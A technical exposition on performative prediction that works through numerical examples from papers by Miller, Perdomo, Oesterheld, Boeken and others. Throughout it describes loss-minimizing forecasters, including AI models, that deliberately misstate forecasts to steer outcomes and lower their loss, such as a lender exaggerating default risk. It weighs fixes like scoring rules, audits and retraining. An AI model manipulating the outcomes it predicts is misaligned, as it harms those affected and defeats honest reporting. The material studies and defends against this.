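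Suppose the leading candidate's margin in a single contest would average 6 points if the forecast were 0, and each point in the forecast reduces that average by half a point. The noise has a standard deviation of 3. A forecaster that ignored its influence would publish 6, the candidate would win by 3 on average, and the expected loss would be 9 + 9 = 18. The stable forecast is 4, with an expected loss of 9, which is the lowest possible because it equals the variance of the noise (calculated here).

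This depends on what the forecaster has to predict. If the noise is normally distributed, an average margin of 3 points gives the candidate an 84% chance of winning, and an average margin of 4 points gives 91%. The margin is equally variable in both cases, but the winner is harder to predict in the first. So a forecaster graded on the margin would have no reason to misstate its forecast, but one graded on who wins generally would, even if both had the same influence on voters.

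The stable and optimal models can also differ for a reason unrelated to noise, when one model covers many contests and is too simple to fit them all. Suppose half the contests have x = 1 and half have x = 3, the margin without influence is 2 in all of them, and the model must forecast θx. Deploying it shifts every margin by −0.5θ. The stable model has θ = 0.667 and an average squared error of 0.556, not counting noise. The optimal model has θ = 0.690 and an error of 0.552. Its larger θ pushes margins closer to zero, where a line through the origin fits them better. Adding a constant term to the model makes the stable and optimal models the same (both results are derived here).

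Kehrenberg and colleagues advise against using these methods for elections. They grant that modelling voters' reactions might make the forecast more accurate, but they think an election forecast should be simple enough to audit and free from attempts to manipulate voters. Their advice applies whether or not the forecast is biased, and even the unbiased forecast of 4 changes the margin.

### Moving only the spread

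In another example by Miller and colleagues, the outcome has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance ε²θ², where θ is the forecast. The forecast doesn't affect the mean, but the standard deviation is proportional to it. In the notation used here, m₀ = μ, m₁ = 0, s₀ = 0 and s₁ = ε. The stable forecast is μ, and the loss-minimizing forecast is μ/(1 + ε²).

Take μ = 10 and ε = 1 (calculated here):

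| Forecast θ | Mean | Standard deviation | Error term | Variance term | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 (loss-minimizing) | 10 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 (stable) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The loss-minimizing forecaster publishes half the true mean, which halves the standard deviation. This forecast doesn't move the mean, so nobody could detect its influence from average outcomes.

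In the first row, the outcome after a forecast of 0 is always exactly 10. But the forecaster can't forecast 10 instead, because that would make the outcome uncertain again. The forecast of 0 makes the outcome perfectly predictable, yet it has the same loss as the honest forecast.

In this example, the forecaster gains very little over the stable forecast when its influence is weak. The gain is ε⁴μ²/(1 + ε²), which for ε = 0.1 and μ = 10 is about 0.01 out of a loss of 1. For ε = 3 and the same μ, the gain is 810 out of a loss of 900, and the forecaster publishes 1 for a quantity that averages 10 (also calculated here). Miller and colleagues note that the stable forecast doesn't depend on ε. A forecaster that retrained on past outcomes would keep publishing 10, however unpredictable its forecasts made those outcomes.

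### A mean that follows the forecast exactly

When m₁ = 1, the mean is m₀ + θ, so every forecast misses it by the same amount, m₀. If m₀ = 0, all forecasts are correct on average and stable; otherwise, none is stable. Either way, the forecasts' expected losses differ only because their variances differ. With m₀ = 0, s₀ = 4 and s₁ = −0.2, the festival's forecaster would announce 20,000 visitors, exactly 20,000 would come, and its loss would be zero.

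Miller and colleagues give an example of this kind, in which the best forecast makes the outcome always zero. Each case has a positive feature x, the model forecasts θx, and the outcome is θx times an exponential random factor with mean 1. This factor also has a standard deviation of 1, so the outcome's mean and standard deviation are both θx. Every θ of zero or more is stable, since the forecast always equals the mean.

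The loss is half the squared difference between y and θx, so the expected loss is half the variance, averaged over the cases, or ½θ²E[x²]. (The paper omits the ½, which doesn't change the best θ.) The only minimum is at θ = 0, where the model forecasts zero for every case and every outcome is zero.

As a rough illustration, a clinic's funding might be proportional to the number of patients a model expects it to treat. If the model forecasts zero, the clinic gets no money and treats nobody, so the forecast is exactly right.

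Miller and colleagues use the example to show that stability can guarantee nothing about the loss, and they are right. They compare it to predicting that a student will do badly in an exam, which may discourage the student from studying and so lower the grade. But a low loss doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, because among the forecasts here that are correct on average, the one with the lowest loss is the one under which nothing happens.

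### Why the low-variance forecast is easy to find

Miller and colleagues ask when the performative risk is convex. If it is, any local minimum is also a global minimum, so a forecaster that keeps moving in whichever direction lowers its loss will approach the best forecast, wherever it starts. The bank-run curve wasn't convex, so small steps could end at 0.031 and miss the better forecast of 1.

In the location-scale model, the error term contributes 2(1 − m₁)² to the curvature of L, and the variance term contributes 2s₁². Neither can be negative, so the curve never bends downwards, however strong the influence is. But in the lending model the variance term bent the curve downwards, which is why the lender switched to forecasts of 0 and 1 when a reached one half. The festival's best forecast instead rises smoothly as m₁ grows.

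The general theorem relies on a condition that Miller and colleagues call mixture dominance. It compares two ways of generating outcomes, using the same fixed forecast to score both. The forecaster can publish a compromise between two other forecasts, or pick one of those two at random and publish it. The condition holds if the compromise never leads to a higher expected loss than the random choice.

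The festival example shows why this holds for location-scale families when the loss is convex in the outcome, as squared loss is. Publishing 10 gives a mean attendance of 10 and a variance of 4. Publishing 8 or 12 with equal probability gives the same mean but a variance of 4.8, of which 4.16 is the average of the two variances and 0.64 comes from the difference between the two means. The squared loss of any fixed forecast is therefore 0.8 higher under the random choice. For a yes-or-no event with a linear response, both methods give the same probability and therefore the same loss.

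A forecaster that publishes a new number changes both the forecast and the outcomes. Mixture dominance covers only changes in the outcomes with the scored forecast held fixed, and the ordinary convexity of squared loss covers only changes in the forecast with the outcomes held fixed, so the two properties together don't guarantee that the risk is convex. The lending model has both when a is above one half, and its risk still curves downwards. Miller and colleagues' theorem therefore needs the limit on influence mentioned earlier, but they prove that location-scale families can do without it if the loss curves upwards strongly enough in the outcome as well as in the forecast.

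Half the squared difference between the outcome z and the forecast θ is ½θ² − θz + ½z². A forecaster that treats outcomes as given can ignore ½z², because its choice of θ doesn't affect that term. But suppose the outcome is always exactly 0.8θ. The performative risk is then 0.02θ², which is lowest at the stable forecast of 0, but if ½z² is left out, the risk is −0.3θ², which is highest there (calculated here). Miller and colleagues use a loss without this term to show that a stable model can be the worst possible one. Retraining would give the same forecasts under either loss, but a forecaster that accounted for its influence on the outcome would choose very different ones.

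With squared loss and the location-scale model, the search is particularly easy because L is a parabola, which three points determine. If a festival's organizers measured average losses of 7.2, 4 and 4 after forecasts of 8, 10 and 12, they could calculate that the minimum is at 11. They wouldn't need to know why the loss is lower there, or that part of the reduction came from changing how visitors book. Real measurements would include sampling error, so they would need data from many festivals under each forecast. Miller and colleagues' two-stage algorithm estimates the forecast's influence directly.

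These results depend on the spread changing linearly with the forecast. Suppose instead that the standard deviation is 4 for any forecast below 14, but at 14 the organizers switch to advance sales only, which lowers it to 1. The honest forecast of 10 has a loss of 16, and small changes in either direction raise it. A forecast of 14 leads to a mean attendance of 11.6 and a loss of 6.76 (calculated here). A forecaster that explored only near 10 would keep forecasting 10, because it would never find the lower loss at 14.

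### Adding a target for the outcome

Miller and colleagues recognise that a low loss may come with bad outcomes. They suggest that a lender may want a model that predicts defaults accurately and also keeps the average default rate low. They propose adding a penalty for the squared distance between each outcome and a target value, and show that the risk stays convex. The penalty doesn't contain the forecast, so it has no effect on retraining. It affects only a forecaster that accounts for its own influence on outcomes.

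However, the penalty can increase the misstatement. Suppose the festival wants attendance to stay near 10,000 and adds attendance's squared distance from that target to the loss, with equal weight. In thousands, the best forecast then rises from 11 to 11.33, and mean attendance rises from 10.4 to 10.53, further from the target. The average squared distance of outcomes from a target includes their variance, so the penalty gives the forecaster a second reason to reduce that variance. If the festival penalizes only the squared distance between mean attendance and the target, the best forecast falls to 10.71 (calculated here).

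A penalty on individual outcomes helps only partly in the example where forecasting zero makes every outcome zero. For a single case with x = 1, a target of 10 and equal weights on the squared loss and the penalty, the best θ is 3.33, so the average outcome is a third of the target (also calculated here).

### How researchers use these models

Kehrenberg and colleagues treat location-scale families as one member of a larger class, in which a model transforms outcomes or features that would have existed without it. They report that some later work keeps only the location part. In a pricing benchmark they describe, for instance, average demand falls as prices rise, but its spread stays the same. The credit simulator also changes only the location.

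A model described as location-scale may let the forecast move only the centre of the outcome's distribution. In *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, Ray, Ratliff and colleagues (2022) describe location-scale distributions as an important class in this field, but their formula adds a shift to a fixed random term, so the spread never changes. An experiment with squared loss and a pure shift in the outcome can test whether a method anticipates its influence on the mean, but not whether the method would reduce the outcome's variance if it could.

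More recent work covers cases where the forecast could change the spread. Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, note that the theoretical guarantees for an earlier method mainly cover a single normally distributed outcome with fixed variance. Their method estimates the forecast's influence on outcomes by deploying slightly different models and comparing the results. They prove that it converges for a much wider range of distributions, including the Poisson, a standard model for counts such as daily sales.

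The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a forecast that changes the average count also changes its variance. Hamaguchi and colleagues use such counts in a pricing example, where the seller maximizes profit. A forecaster that minimized squared loss would instead have a reason to understate sales if they rise with its forecast. Suppose average sales are 6 + 0.4θ, where θ is the forecast. The stable forecast is then 10, but a forecast of 9.44 minimizes the loss, lowering average sales from 10 to 9.78 and the loss from 10 to 9.89 (calculated here).

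Fitting the wrong model can accidentally remove the incentive. Kehrenberg and colleagues caution that methods based on an estimated distribution map assume one can model the map correctly. If the festival's forecaster estimated the effect on mean attendance correctly but assumed a constant spread, it would publish an honest forecast of 10, and its loss would be 0.4 higher than necessary.

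## Whether another scoring rule removes the incentive

Most of the examples so far use squared loss. A different scoring rule can make the forecaster's misstatement much smaller, but all proper rules share a property that leaves some incentive to misstate in almost every case.

### What all proper rules have in common

Take one forecast p for a yes-or-no event. It has one penalty if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so its expected penalty changes in a straight line as the true probability q changes. Every possible forecast has such a line. An honest forecaster's expected loss at each q is the height of the lowest line there, and the lowest parts of many straight lines form a curve that never bends upwards. Call this curve H(q). It is the loss that remains even if the forecast is exactly right. The expected loss of any forecast is then

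D(p, q) + H(q),

where D is the height of the forecast's line above the curve, which is zero for a correct forecast. Boeken and colleagues call D the divergence and H the generalised entropy. For the two most common rules, they are:

| Rule | Divergence D(p, q) | Uncertainty H(q) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | (p − q)² | q(1 − q) |
| Logarithmic loss | q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) | −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) |

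If the forecast influences the event, q becomes q(p) in both terms. As with squared loss, only the uncertainty term, H, has a nonzero slope at a self-fulfilling forecast, so the loss has slope H′(q)q′ there. Under a smooth, strictly proper rule, H curves downwards everywhere, so its slope is zero at one probability at most. At any other self-fulfilling forecast between 0 and 1, a forecaster with some influence can lower its loss by misstating the probability.

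This also explains the theorem by Oesterheld and colleagues that, for a random response curve, a self-fulfilling forecast between 0 and 1 is almost never optimal. Such a forecast can be optimal only if the response curve meets the diagonal exactly where H is flat, or is itself flat where they meet. A smooth curve drawn at random has probability zero of doing either.

The designer of a scoring rule can choose where H is flat. Suppose the rule adds 0.4 to the forecaster's squared loss whenever the event happens. This addition doesn't depend on the forecast, so the rule is still strictly proper, but H is now flat at 0.7 instead of 0.5. For the borrower with b = 0.7 and a = 0.4 from the lending example, the honest forecast of 0.7 now has the lowest expected loss (calculated here). But the designer had to know the borrower's baseline to choose the 0.4, and the forecast was supposed to reveal that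 baseline.

Even this penalty doesn't remove the incentive if the forecast's influence is strong. With a = 0.9, the honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.49, including the penalty, while a forecast of 0 has an expected loss of only 0.098 (also calculated here). Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has this weakness. For any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response that makes that forecast the only self-fulfilling one but gives some other forecast a better score. Their proof uses a response that follows the forecast almost exactly, so the forecaster can make the outcome more predictable with hardly any error.

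### The lender under logarithmic loss

With b = 0.7 and a = 0.4, the probability of default is q(p) = 0.42 + 0.4p. Under squared loss, the lender's best forecast was certain default. The next table compares this with its best forecast under logarithmic loss (calculated here):

| Rule | Best forecast | Probability of default | Divergence | Uncertainty | Expected loss | Loss if honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
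| Squared | 1 | 0.820 | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.180 | 0.210 |
| Logarithmic | 0.848 | 0.759 | 0.027 | 0.552 | 0.579 | 0.611 |

The two losses are on different scales, but the forecasts can be compared. As in the bank-run example, logarithmic loss rules out a forecast of 1. The lender still exaggerates in the same direction, but its forecast raises the borrower's probability of default by 6 percentage points instead of 12.

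A scoring rule that rules out certain forecasts can still favor nearly certain ones. If a were 0.9, the best forecast under logarithmic loss would be about 0.993, and the borrower's probability of default would be 96%, compared with 97% under squared loss (both calculated here).

### How large the misstatement can be

If the best forecast for a yes-or-no event is strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of the loss there is zero. Solving for the misstatement gives

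p − q(p) = q′(p) × H′(p)/H″(p).

The misstatement is the influence multiplied by the ratio of H's slope to its curvature. The slope measures how much the forecaster gains from a more predictable outcome, and the curvature measures how heavily the rule penalizes errors. For squared loss, the ratio is p − 1/2, which gives the bound in the section on small misstatements. For logarithmic loss, it is p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)), which never exceeds 0.224. With an influence of a, the forecast can be off by up to 0.5a under squared loss but only 0.224a under logarithmic loss. The lender's misstatement of 8.9 percentage points is almost the maximum for a = 0.4.

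Logarithmic loss does less well for rare events when the misstatement is measured relative to the event's probability. With a = 0.1 and a baseline of 5%, the forecast that minimizes expected loss is 3.7%, but the default then happens 4.9% of the time (calculated here). Oesterheld and colleagues also measured the misstatement in log odds, a scale on which the difference between 1% and 0.1% is large, and found that it stays high for self-fulfilling forecasts close to 0 and 1.

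For any number of outcomes, their general bound is the greatest influence times the size of H's slope, divided by H's smallest curvature. For the quadratic score, which is equivalent to squared loss, the bound is the influence times the distance between the forecast and a uniform forecast. In straight-line distance, as before, the bound is at most 0.71 times the influence for two outcomes, 0.82 for three and 0.89 for five.

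They simulated linear responses under the quadratic score to see how close forecasters come to these limits. With two outcomes, the largest misstatement equals the bound for slopes (a) up to 0.5. At steeper slopes it shrinks, because the forecast can't go past 0 or 1 and the outcome follows it more closely. The largest misstatement rises from 0 percentage points without influence to 25 at a = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at a = 1 (calculated here).

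In the 948 completed runs with five outcomes, the best forecast was on average 0.100 away from the resulting probabilities and 0.152 away from the self-fulfilling forecast. These distances correspond to moving about 7 and 11 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another (our conversion). A minority of large misstatements raises the averages, and the medians are 0.076 and 0.092.

The bound based on influence alone exceeded the actual misstatement here by 0.40 on average. The version that also uses the forecast's distance from uniform exceeded it by only 0.06, but one can calculate it only after seeing the forecast. The misstatement correlated somewhat more strongly with the self-fulfilling forecast's distance from uniform (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31).

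These averages describe the random responses in the simulation, not forecasts in general. Judging by the line that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted to their results, the average influence was about 0.56, far more than the 0.025 estimated earlier for credit card interest rates.

### Exponential rules for two outcomes

The misstatement depends on the ratio of H's slope to its curvature, so a designer could look for a rule that keeps this ratio small at every probability. Oesterheld and colleagues show that an exponential rule does this for a yes-or-no event. Its uncertainty term is H(q) = −e^(Kq), up to a constant factor, where the designer chooses K. Each differentiation multiplies the exponential by K, so the ratio is 1/K everywhere.

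With K = 40, the lender with a = 0.4 misstates the default probability by 0.4/40, or one percentage point. It forecasts 71.7% for a borrower who then defaults with probability 70.7%. A designer who knows an upper limit on the influence can make the misstatement as small as they like by choosing a larger K.

However, this rule makes the penalties extremely uneven. The divergence from misstating a probability of 0.7 by one percentage point is e^16, or almost 9 million, times as large as from misstating a probability of 0.3 by the same amount (calculated here). Oesterheld and colleagues comment that it would be unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near some probabilities and a few cents near others. An AI model trained with such a rule might predict much less accurately in the range where the penalties are small.

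They also prove that no proper rule for two outcomes can avoid this problem. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes, so keeping the slope small compared with the curvature forces the slope to grow at least exponentially with distance from the point where it is zero. Their theorem still applies between probabilities of, say, 1/4 and 3/4, so the problem isn't limited to forecasts near 0 or 1.

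An accurate forecast can also be manipulative, since the forecaster still prefers either the highest or the lowest self-fulfilling forecast. Under the exponential rule it prefers the highest, because the uncertainty term falls as the event's probability rises from 0 to 1. In the bank-run example with K = 40, it would forecast a 93.2% chance of a run, and the actual chance would be 91.9%. Under the mirror-image rule, H(q) = −e^(−Kq), it would forecast 8.6%, and the actual chance would be 9.5% (both examples calculated here).

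A designer who knew which outcome was better could use this to make a slightly inaccurate forecaster choose the better future. But the rule would then favor one outcome over another, and if the designer picked the wrong version, the result would be a bank run that the forecaster predicted almost perfectly.

### Why three outcomes are harder

With three or more outcomes, a forecaster can misstate the relative chances of two of them to influence the third. Suppose three candidates, A, B and C, have chances of 20%, 20% and 60% if the forecast treats A and B equally. For every 10 points by which the forecast favours A over B, C's chance rises by one point, taken equally from A and B. Under the quadratic score, the best forecast is as follows (an invented example, calculated here):

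| Candidate | Published forecast | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 23.7% | 19.6% |
| B | 15.5% | 19.6% |
| C | 60.8% | 60.8% |

The forecast for C is exactly right. The forecaster favours A over B only because this makes C's victory more likely and so the election more predictable.

Oesterheld and colleagues use this kind of misstatement to prove that no proper scoring rule for three outcomes can make the misstatement arbitrarily small for all responses with a given influence. All possible forecasts for three outcomes form a triangle. Contour lines on this triangle connect probabilities with the same uncertainty H, like lines of equal height on a map. If a forecast moves along a contour line while its influence pushes the actual probabilities across the line towards lower uncertainty, the forecaster gets a more predictable outcome.

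An exponential rule can heavily penalize errors that cross the contour lines. For errors along a contour line, however, the penalty depends on how sharply the line bends, and a line that surrounds a large area can't bend sharply everywhere. Where the line is nearly straight, the penalty for misstating the forecast along it is small compared with what the forecaster gains from the more predictable outcome. This problem doesn't arise with two outcomes, because the possible forecasts form a line segment and no error can run along a contour line.

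The theorem shows that for any proper rule, there is some response for which the misstatement is at least a fixed fraction of the influence when the influence is weak. The proof gives a fraction of only about 1.3%, compared with the upper limit of 82% for the quadratic score. The theorem therefore allows for rules much better than the quadratic score, although none can be perfect.

### Audits

Chan's fines for deviating from the baseline can't make honesty optimal under a strictly proper rule, apart from the special cases mentioned earlier, but they can reduce the misstatement a great deal. If the expected fine is c times the squared deviation, his formula gives these values for the lender with b = 0.7 and a = 0.4 under squared loss (calculated here):

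| Fine c | Best forecast | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.767 | 0.727 |
| 10 | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| 100 | 0.701 | 0.700 |

A fine with c = 1 removes most of the exaggeration, but c has to be 7.8 to bring the forecast within one percentage point of the baseline.

Some misstatement remains because the fine has zero slope at the baseline. If the expected fine were instead proportional to the size of the deviation, even the smallest misstatement would carry an expected fine of the same order as its benefit. In the example, an expected fine of 0.16 times the deviation would be enough to make the honest forecast optimal (derived here). An auditor could produce such a fine by charging a fixed amount and catching misstatements with a probability proportional to their size.

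Chan's own solution is to stop paying the expert for accuracy and instead pay a constant amount minus the expected audit cost. This payment doesn't depend on whether the event happens, so the expert gains nothing by making the event more predictable. The expert does best by reporting the baseline, which avoids the fine.

The constant payment is not a strictly proper scoring rule, because without the audit every forecast would pay the same. The whole incentive to be honest comes from the audit, and the auditor needs to know the baseline well enough to detect deviations from it. Chan acknowledges this limitation and notes that a false forecast may sometimes look as plausible as the true probability. He also considers it unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm, whereas a salary with penalties is familiar for human experts.

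The audit must also check the forecast against the right number. In the election example, an expert who is audited and receives a constant payment would publish the baseline of 80%, which is too high once published.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

In the earlier social distancing example, the forecaster published a conditional forecast for each option. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables can affect which others, a correct set of such forecasts is guaranteed to exist exactly when the condition (here, the decision about distancing) blocks every path by which the forecast could affect the outcome.

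This solves the problem of existence but not the problem of incentives. In the earlier example, only the forecast for the rejected option was false, but the forecast for the chosen option can be false too. Suppose an outbreak has a probability of 50% with distancing and 90% without, and the government drops distancing only if the forecast without it is 80% or lower. An honest forecaster has an expected squared loss of 0.25, because the government keeps distancing. A forecaster that reports 80% without distancing gets the government to drop it and has an expected loss of only 0.10, even though that forecast is ten percentage points too low (calculated here). Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail in this way even if every option always has some chance of being chosen.

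One solution from Boeken and colleagues is to give the forecaster the decision maker's utility as its reward. The decision maker chooses the option that looks best according to the forecasts, so the forecaster's reward is highest when its forecasts lead to the best option. Many inaccurate sets of forecasts would lead to the same choice, so Boeken and colleagues add a strictly proper score for the chosen option, scaled down so that it can't outweigh the difference in utility between two options.

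For example, let the utility be 1 without an outbreak and 0 with one, ignoring the downsides of distancing. Expected utility is 0.5 with distancing and 0.1 without. The forecaster's reward is the utility plus 0.3 times an accuracy score, which is 1 minus its squared loss. Its average reward is 0.725 if its list is honest, and 0.373 if the list falsely gives a 95% risk with distancing and so leads the government to reject distancing (calculated here). The false list adds 0.048 to the accuracy part of the reward but reduces the utility part by 0.4.

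This requires the decision maker to state its utility, choose strictly according to the forecasts and know a lower limit on the difference between options. The condition must also block the forecast's influence on the outcome. Even then, the forecaster has no strict incentive to be right about the options the decision maker rejects.

Another approach is to choose the option at random and divide the forecaster's penalty by the probability of the chosen option. If the government picks distancing 95% of the time, the penalty when it picks the other option is multiplied by 20. Both forecasts then have equal weight in the expected penalty, whatever the government's probabilities are, so the forecaster can't lower its expected penalty by changing those probabilities. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works if every option always has a positive probability and the condition blocks the forecast's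 influence. The government must know the probabilities or estimate them without bias, and must sometimes choose an option it expects to be worse.

They concede that it may be hard to justify the assumption that a condition blocks all of the forecast's influence. Their theory also assumes a choice among separate options, so a lender choosing an interest rate from a continuous range would have to divide that range into steps.

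### Scoring the error without the variance

The other main proposal by Boeken and colleagues removes the uncertainty term from the score, leaving only the divergence. This can work without blocking the forecast's influence, as long as a correct forecast exists. The person scoring the forecast doesn't know the true probability but can estimate the divergence from several outcomes that follow the same forecast.

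With two borrowers, their estimator for squared loss reduces to a product (derived here):

(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p).

Here y₁ and y₂ are 1 for a borrower who defaults and 0 for one who repays. The square of a single error includes the chance part of the outcome. The product of two independent errors has expected value (q(p) − p)², because the chance parts average out. For more borrowers, the estimator averages this product over all pairs.

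Under this score, the lender with b = 0.7 and a = 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.36(p − 0.7)², which is lowest at the honest forecast of 0.7. Forecasting certain default still makes default more predictable, but the lender gains nothing from this and has an expected loss of 0.032. The forecaster also has no reason to prefer one self-fulfilling forecast over another, since all of them have an expected loss of zero. If the score could be applied in the bank-run example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would be equally good.

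The method needs at least two outcomes for each condition in the forecast, so it can't score a forecast about a single bank. The outcomes must also be independent. If a recession makes borrowers default together, the expected product includes the covariance between their outcomes, and a forecaster that could reduce this covariance would again have a reason to influence the outcomes (derived here).

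Boeken and colleagues also mention work in which several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. This can cancel the uncertainty term without repeated outcomes. Suppose one forecaster publishes p, and a second then submits a private forecast r that doesn't affect the event. The first is scored on its squared loss minus the second's, which on average is (p − q(p))² − (r − q(p))², because both losses include the same variance and it cancels. A well-informed rival would submit r = q(p), so the first forecaster would have only its own squared error, (p − q(p))², to minimize (derived here).

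The rival's forecast has to account for how the event responds to the published forecast. A rival that always submitted one half would have a squared loss of 0.25 whatever happened. Subtracting that constant doesn't change which forecast is best, so the lender would go back to forecasting certain default.

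## Which training procedures arrive at the low-variance forecast

The examples so far assume a forecaster that compares forecasts by the loss each would have after people reacted to it. Ordinary machine learning instead fits a model to existing data, and the fitted model may then change later data. Whether training leads to the honest forecast or the loss-minimizing one depends on how the procedure evaluates a change to the model.

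### The missing part of the gradient

Many training procedures use gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates the slope of the loss and adjusts the model a little downhill. If the model influences the data, this slope has two parts.

Miller and colleagues show both parts for an outcome with a normal distribution, whose mean is εθ after a forecast of θ and whose variance is always 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the slope of the performative risk is

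PR′(θ) = (1 − ε)θ + ε(ε − 1)θ.

The first term is the slope of the loss with the distribution of outcomes held fixed, and anyone who has observed those outcomes can estimate it. The second term accounts for how the forecast changes that distribution. It averages the loss over possible outcomes, weighting each by how much more or less likely a slightly higher forecast would make it. To calculate this term, the forecaster has to know how the distribution depends on the forecast.

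Suppose ε = 1.5 and the forecast is 2. The mean outcome is 3, so the first term is −1. A procedure that uses only this term raises the forecast. But the second term is +1.5, so the full slope is 0.5 and raising the forecast increases the loss. A forecaster that keeps publishing the latest mean goes from 2 to 3, 4.5 and 6.75 and never settles. Descending the full slope leads to a forecast of 0, which is correct (calculated here).

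The variance is fixed in this example, so the honest forecast also minimizes the loss, and the second term affects only whether the procedure gets there. If the forecast also affects the spread, the two procedures have different destinations. In the earlier example with mean μ and standard deviation εθ, the first term is θ − μ and the second is ε²θ. With μ = 10 and ε = 1, they take these values (calculated here):

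| Forecast θ | Slope on given data | Slope from the shift in the data | Full slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | −3 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | −7 | 3 | −4 |

A procedure that uses only the second column stops at the honest forecast of 10, while one that uses the full slope continues to the loss-minimizing forecast of 5.

For a yes-or-no event under squared loss, the missing term is (1 − 2p)q′(p). With b = 0.7 and a = 0.1, it equals −0.04 at the honest forecast, the same as the slope of the variance found earlier. A procedure without this term therefore does not push the forecast from 0.7 to 0.725.

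### Where retraining ends

Retraining fits each new model to the data that the previous one produced, so it uses only the first term. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The distance between two distributions is how far the data must move, on average, to turn one into the other. γ is the smallest curvature of the loss in the parameters, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. For squared loss and a single forecast, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the slope of the response function is between −1 and 1.

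Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the borrower with b = 0.7 and a = 0.4, a lender that starts with a forecast of 0.2 next publishes 0.5, 0.62, 0.668 and 0.687, and approaches 0.7 (calculated here). The lender's expected loss at 0.7 is 0.21. A forecast of certain default would lower it to 0.18, but retraining never evaluates that forecast on the defaults that would follow it.

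Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for a procedure that takes one gradient step per round instead of refitting the whole model, although the forecast's influence on the outcome has to be weaker. They also show what can happen when their conditions don't hold. Suppose the outcome is always 0 after a forecast of at least one half and always 1 after a lower forecast. Retraining then produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0, and every one is wrong.

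If influence is weak, retraining can't end far from the loss-minimizing forecast. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For a yes-or-no event with a straight-line response, this limit equals a, the strength of influence (derived here). At a = 0.025, the estimate for credit card interest rates, the two forecasts are at most 2.5 percentage points apart. At a = 0.4 they can be up to 40 points apart, and for the borrower with b = 0.7 they are 30 points apart.

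Convergence also doesn't guarantee a low loss. Miller and colleagues point out that retraining is certain to converge up to some level of influence, but the performative risk is certain to be convex only up to half that level. Between the two limits, retraining can converge to the worst model available. With b = 0.5 and a = 0.8, it settles at a forecast of 0.5, which has the highest possible loss, 0.25, while a forecast of 0 or 1 has a loss of 0.10 (calculated here).

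Retraining can do harm even when it doesn't favor low variance. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a paper about detecting whether predictions affect outcomes, cites earlier findings that if people rely too much on a model's predictions and the model later trains on data it made predictions about, its false positive rate can rise.

### Searching on the realized loss

A forecaster can include the missing term without calculating it. It publishes slightly different forecasts, measures the loss on each after people react, and moves towards the forecasts with lower losses. Computer scientists call such methods derivative-free because they use only measured losses.

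Take b = 0.7 and a = 0.1 again. The expected loss is 0.210 for a forecast of 0.75 and 0.214 for a forecast of 0.65. Dividing the difference in loss by the distance between the forecasts gives a slope of −0.04 at 0.7, which is the full slope, including the missing term. The search therefore raises the forecast, which ends near 0.725 with enough data. The search takes the variance into account without measuring it separately, because the variance is part of each measured loss.

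The forecaster would need about 4,400 events at each of the two forecasts for the difference in loss to be as large as its standard error (both results are calculated here). The slope is smaller and harder to measure closer to 0.725. Models with many parameters need even more observations, because the number of samples that derivative-free methods need to come within Δ of the lowest risk grows roughly with d²/Δ², where d is the number of parameters.

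### Estimating the influence first

Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method that needs far fewer samples. In the first stage, the forecaster deploys a series of models with randomly chosen parameters, observes one data point after each, and fits a straight line to estimate how strongly the parameters shift the data. It then deploys a model with all parameters set to zero to collect data without this shift. In the second stage, it adds the estimated shift for other models to these data to simulate the results of deploying them, and chooses the model with the lowest simulated loss. If the data have about as many dimensions as the model, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to d/Δ. For d = 10 and Δ = 0.01, this is about 1,000 samples instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

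The experiments tested the method on a simulated regression, in which the model's parameters shift all outcomes by the same amount, and on the credit scoring simulator. They compared it with a derivative-free method and two forms of gradient descent that look for stable points, running each procedure 50 times.

| Task and influence | Descent towards a stable point | Derivative-free search | Two-stage method |
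|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, ε = 0.01 | Came close to the lowest risk | Not described separately | Converged after few samples |
| Regression, ε = 100 | Made no progress | Better, but slow | Converged after few samples |
| Credit, ε = 0.0001 | Lower accuracy than the other two | Still improving after a million samples | Converged after a few thousand samples |
| Credit, ε = 100 | Little improvement after 10,000 samples | No useful accuracy | Only slightly less accurate than with weak influence |

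An example with one feature explains the gap in the second row. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and variance 1, the best weight would be 1 if forecasts had no influence on outcomes, and each unit of weight shifts every outcome by 100. The regression has no constant term to absorb this shift. The stable model has a weight of 1 and a loss of 5,000 beyond the unavoidable noise. The optimal model has a weight of about 0.0001, which almost removes the shift, and a loss of about 0.5 (calculated here).

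Miller and colleagues take the third row as further evidence that stable models can be much worse than optimal ones. But with ε = 0.0001, applicants would change a feature with a weight of 10 by only 0.001, so slow convergence may explain some of that gap.

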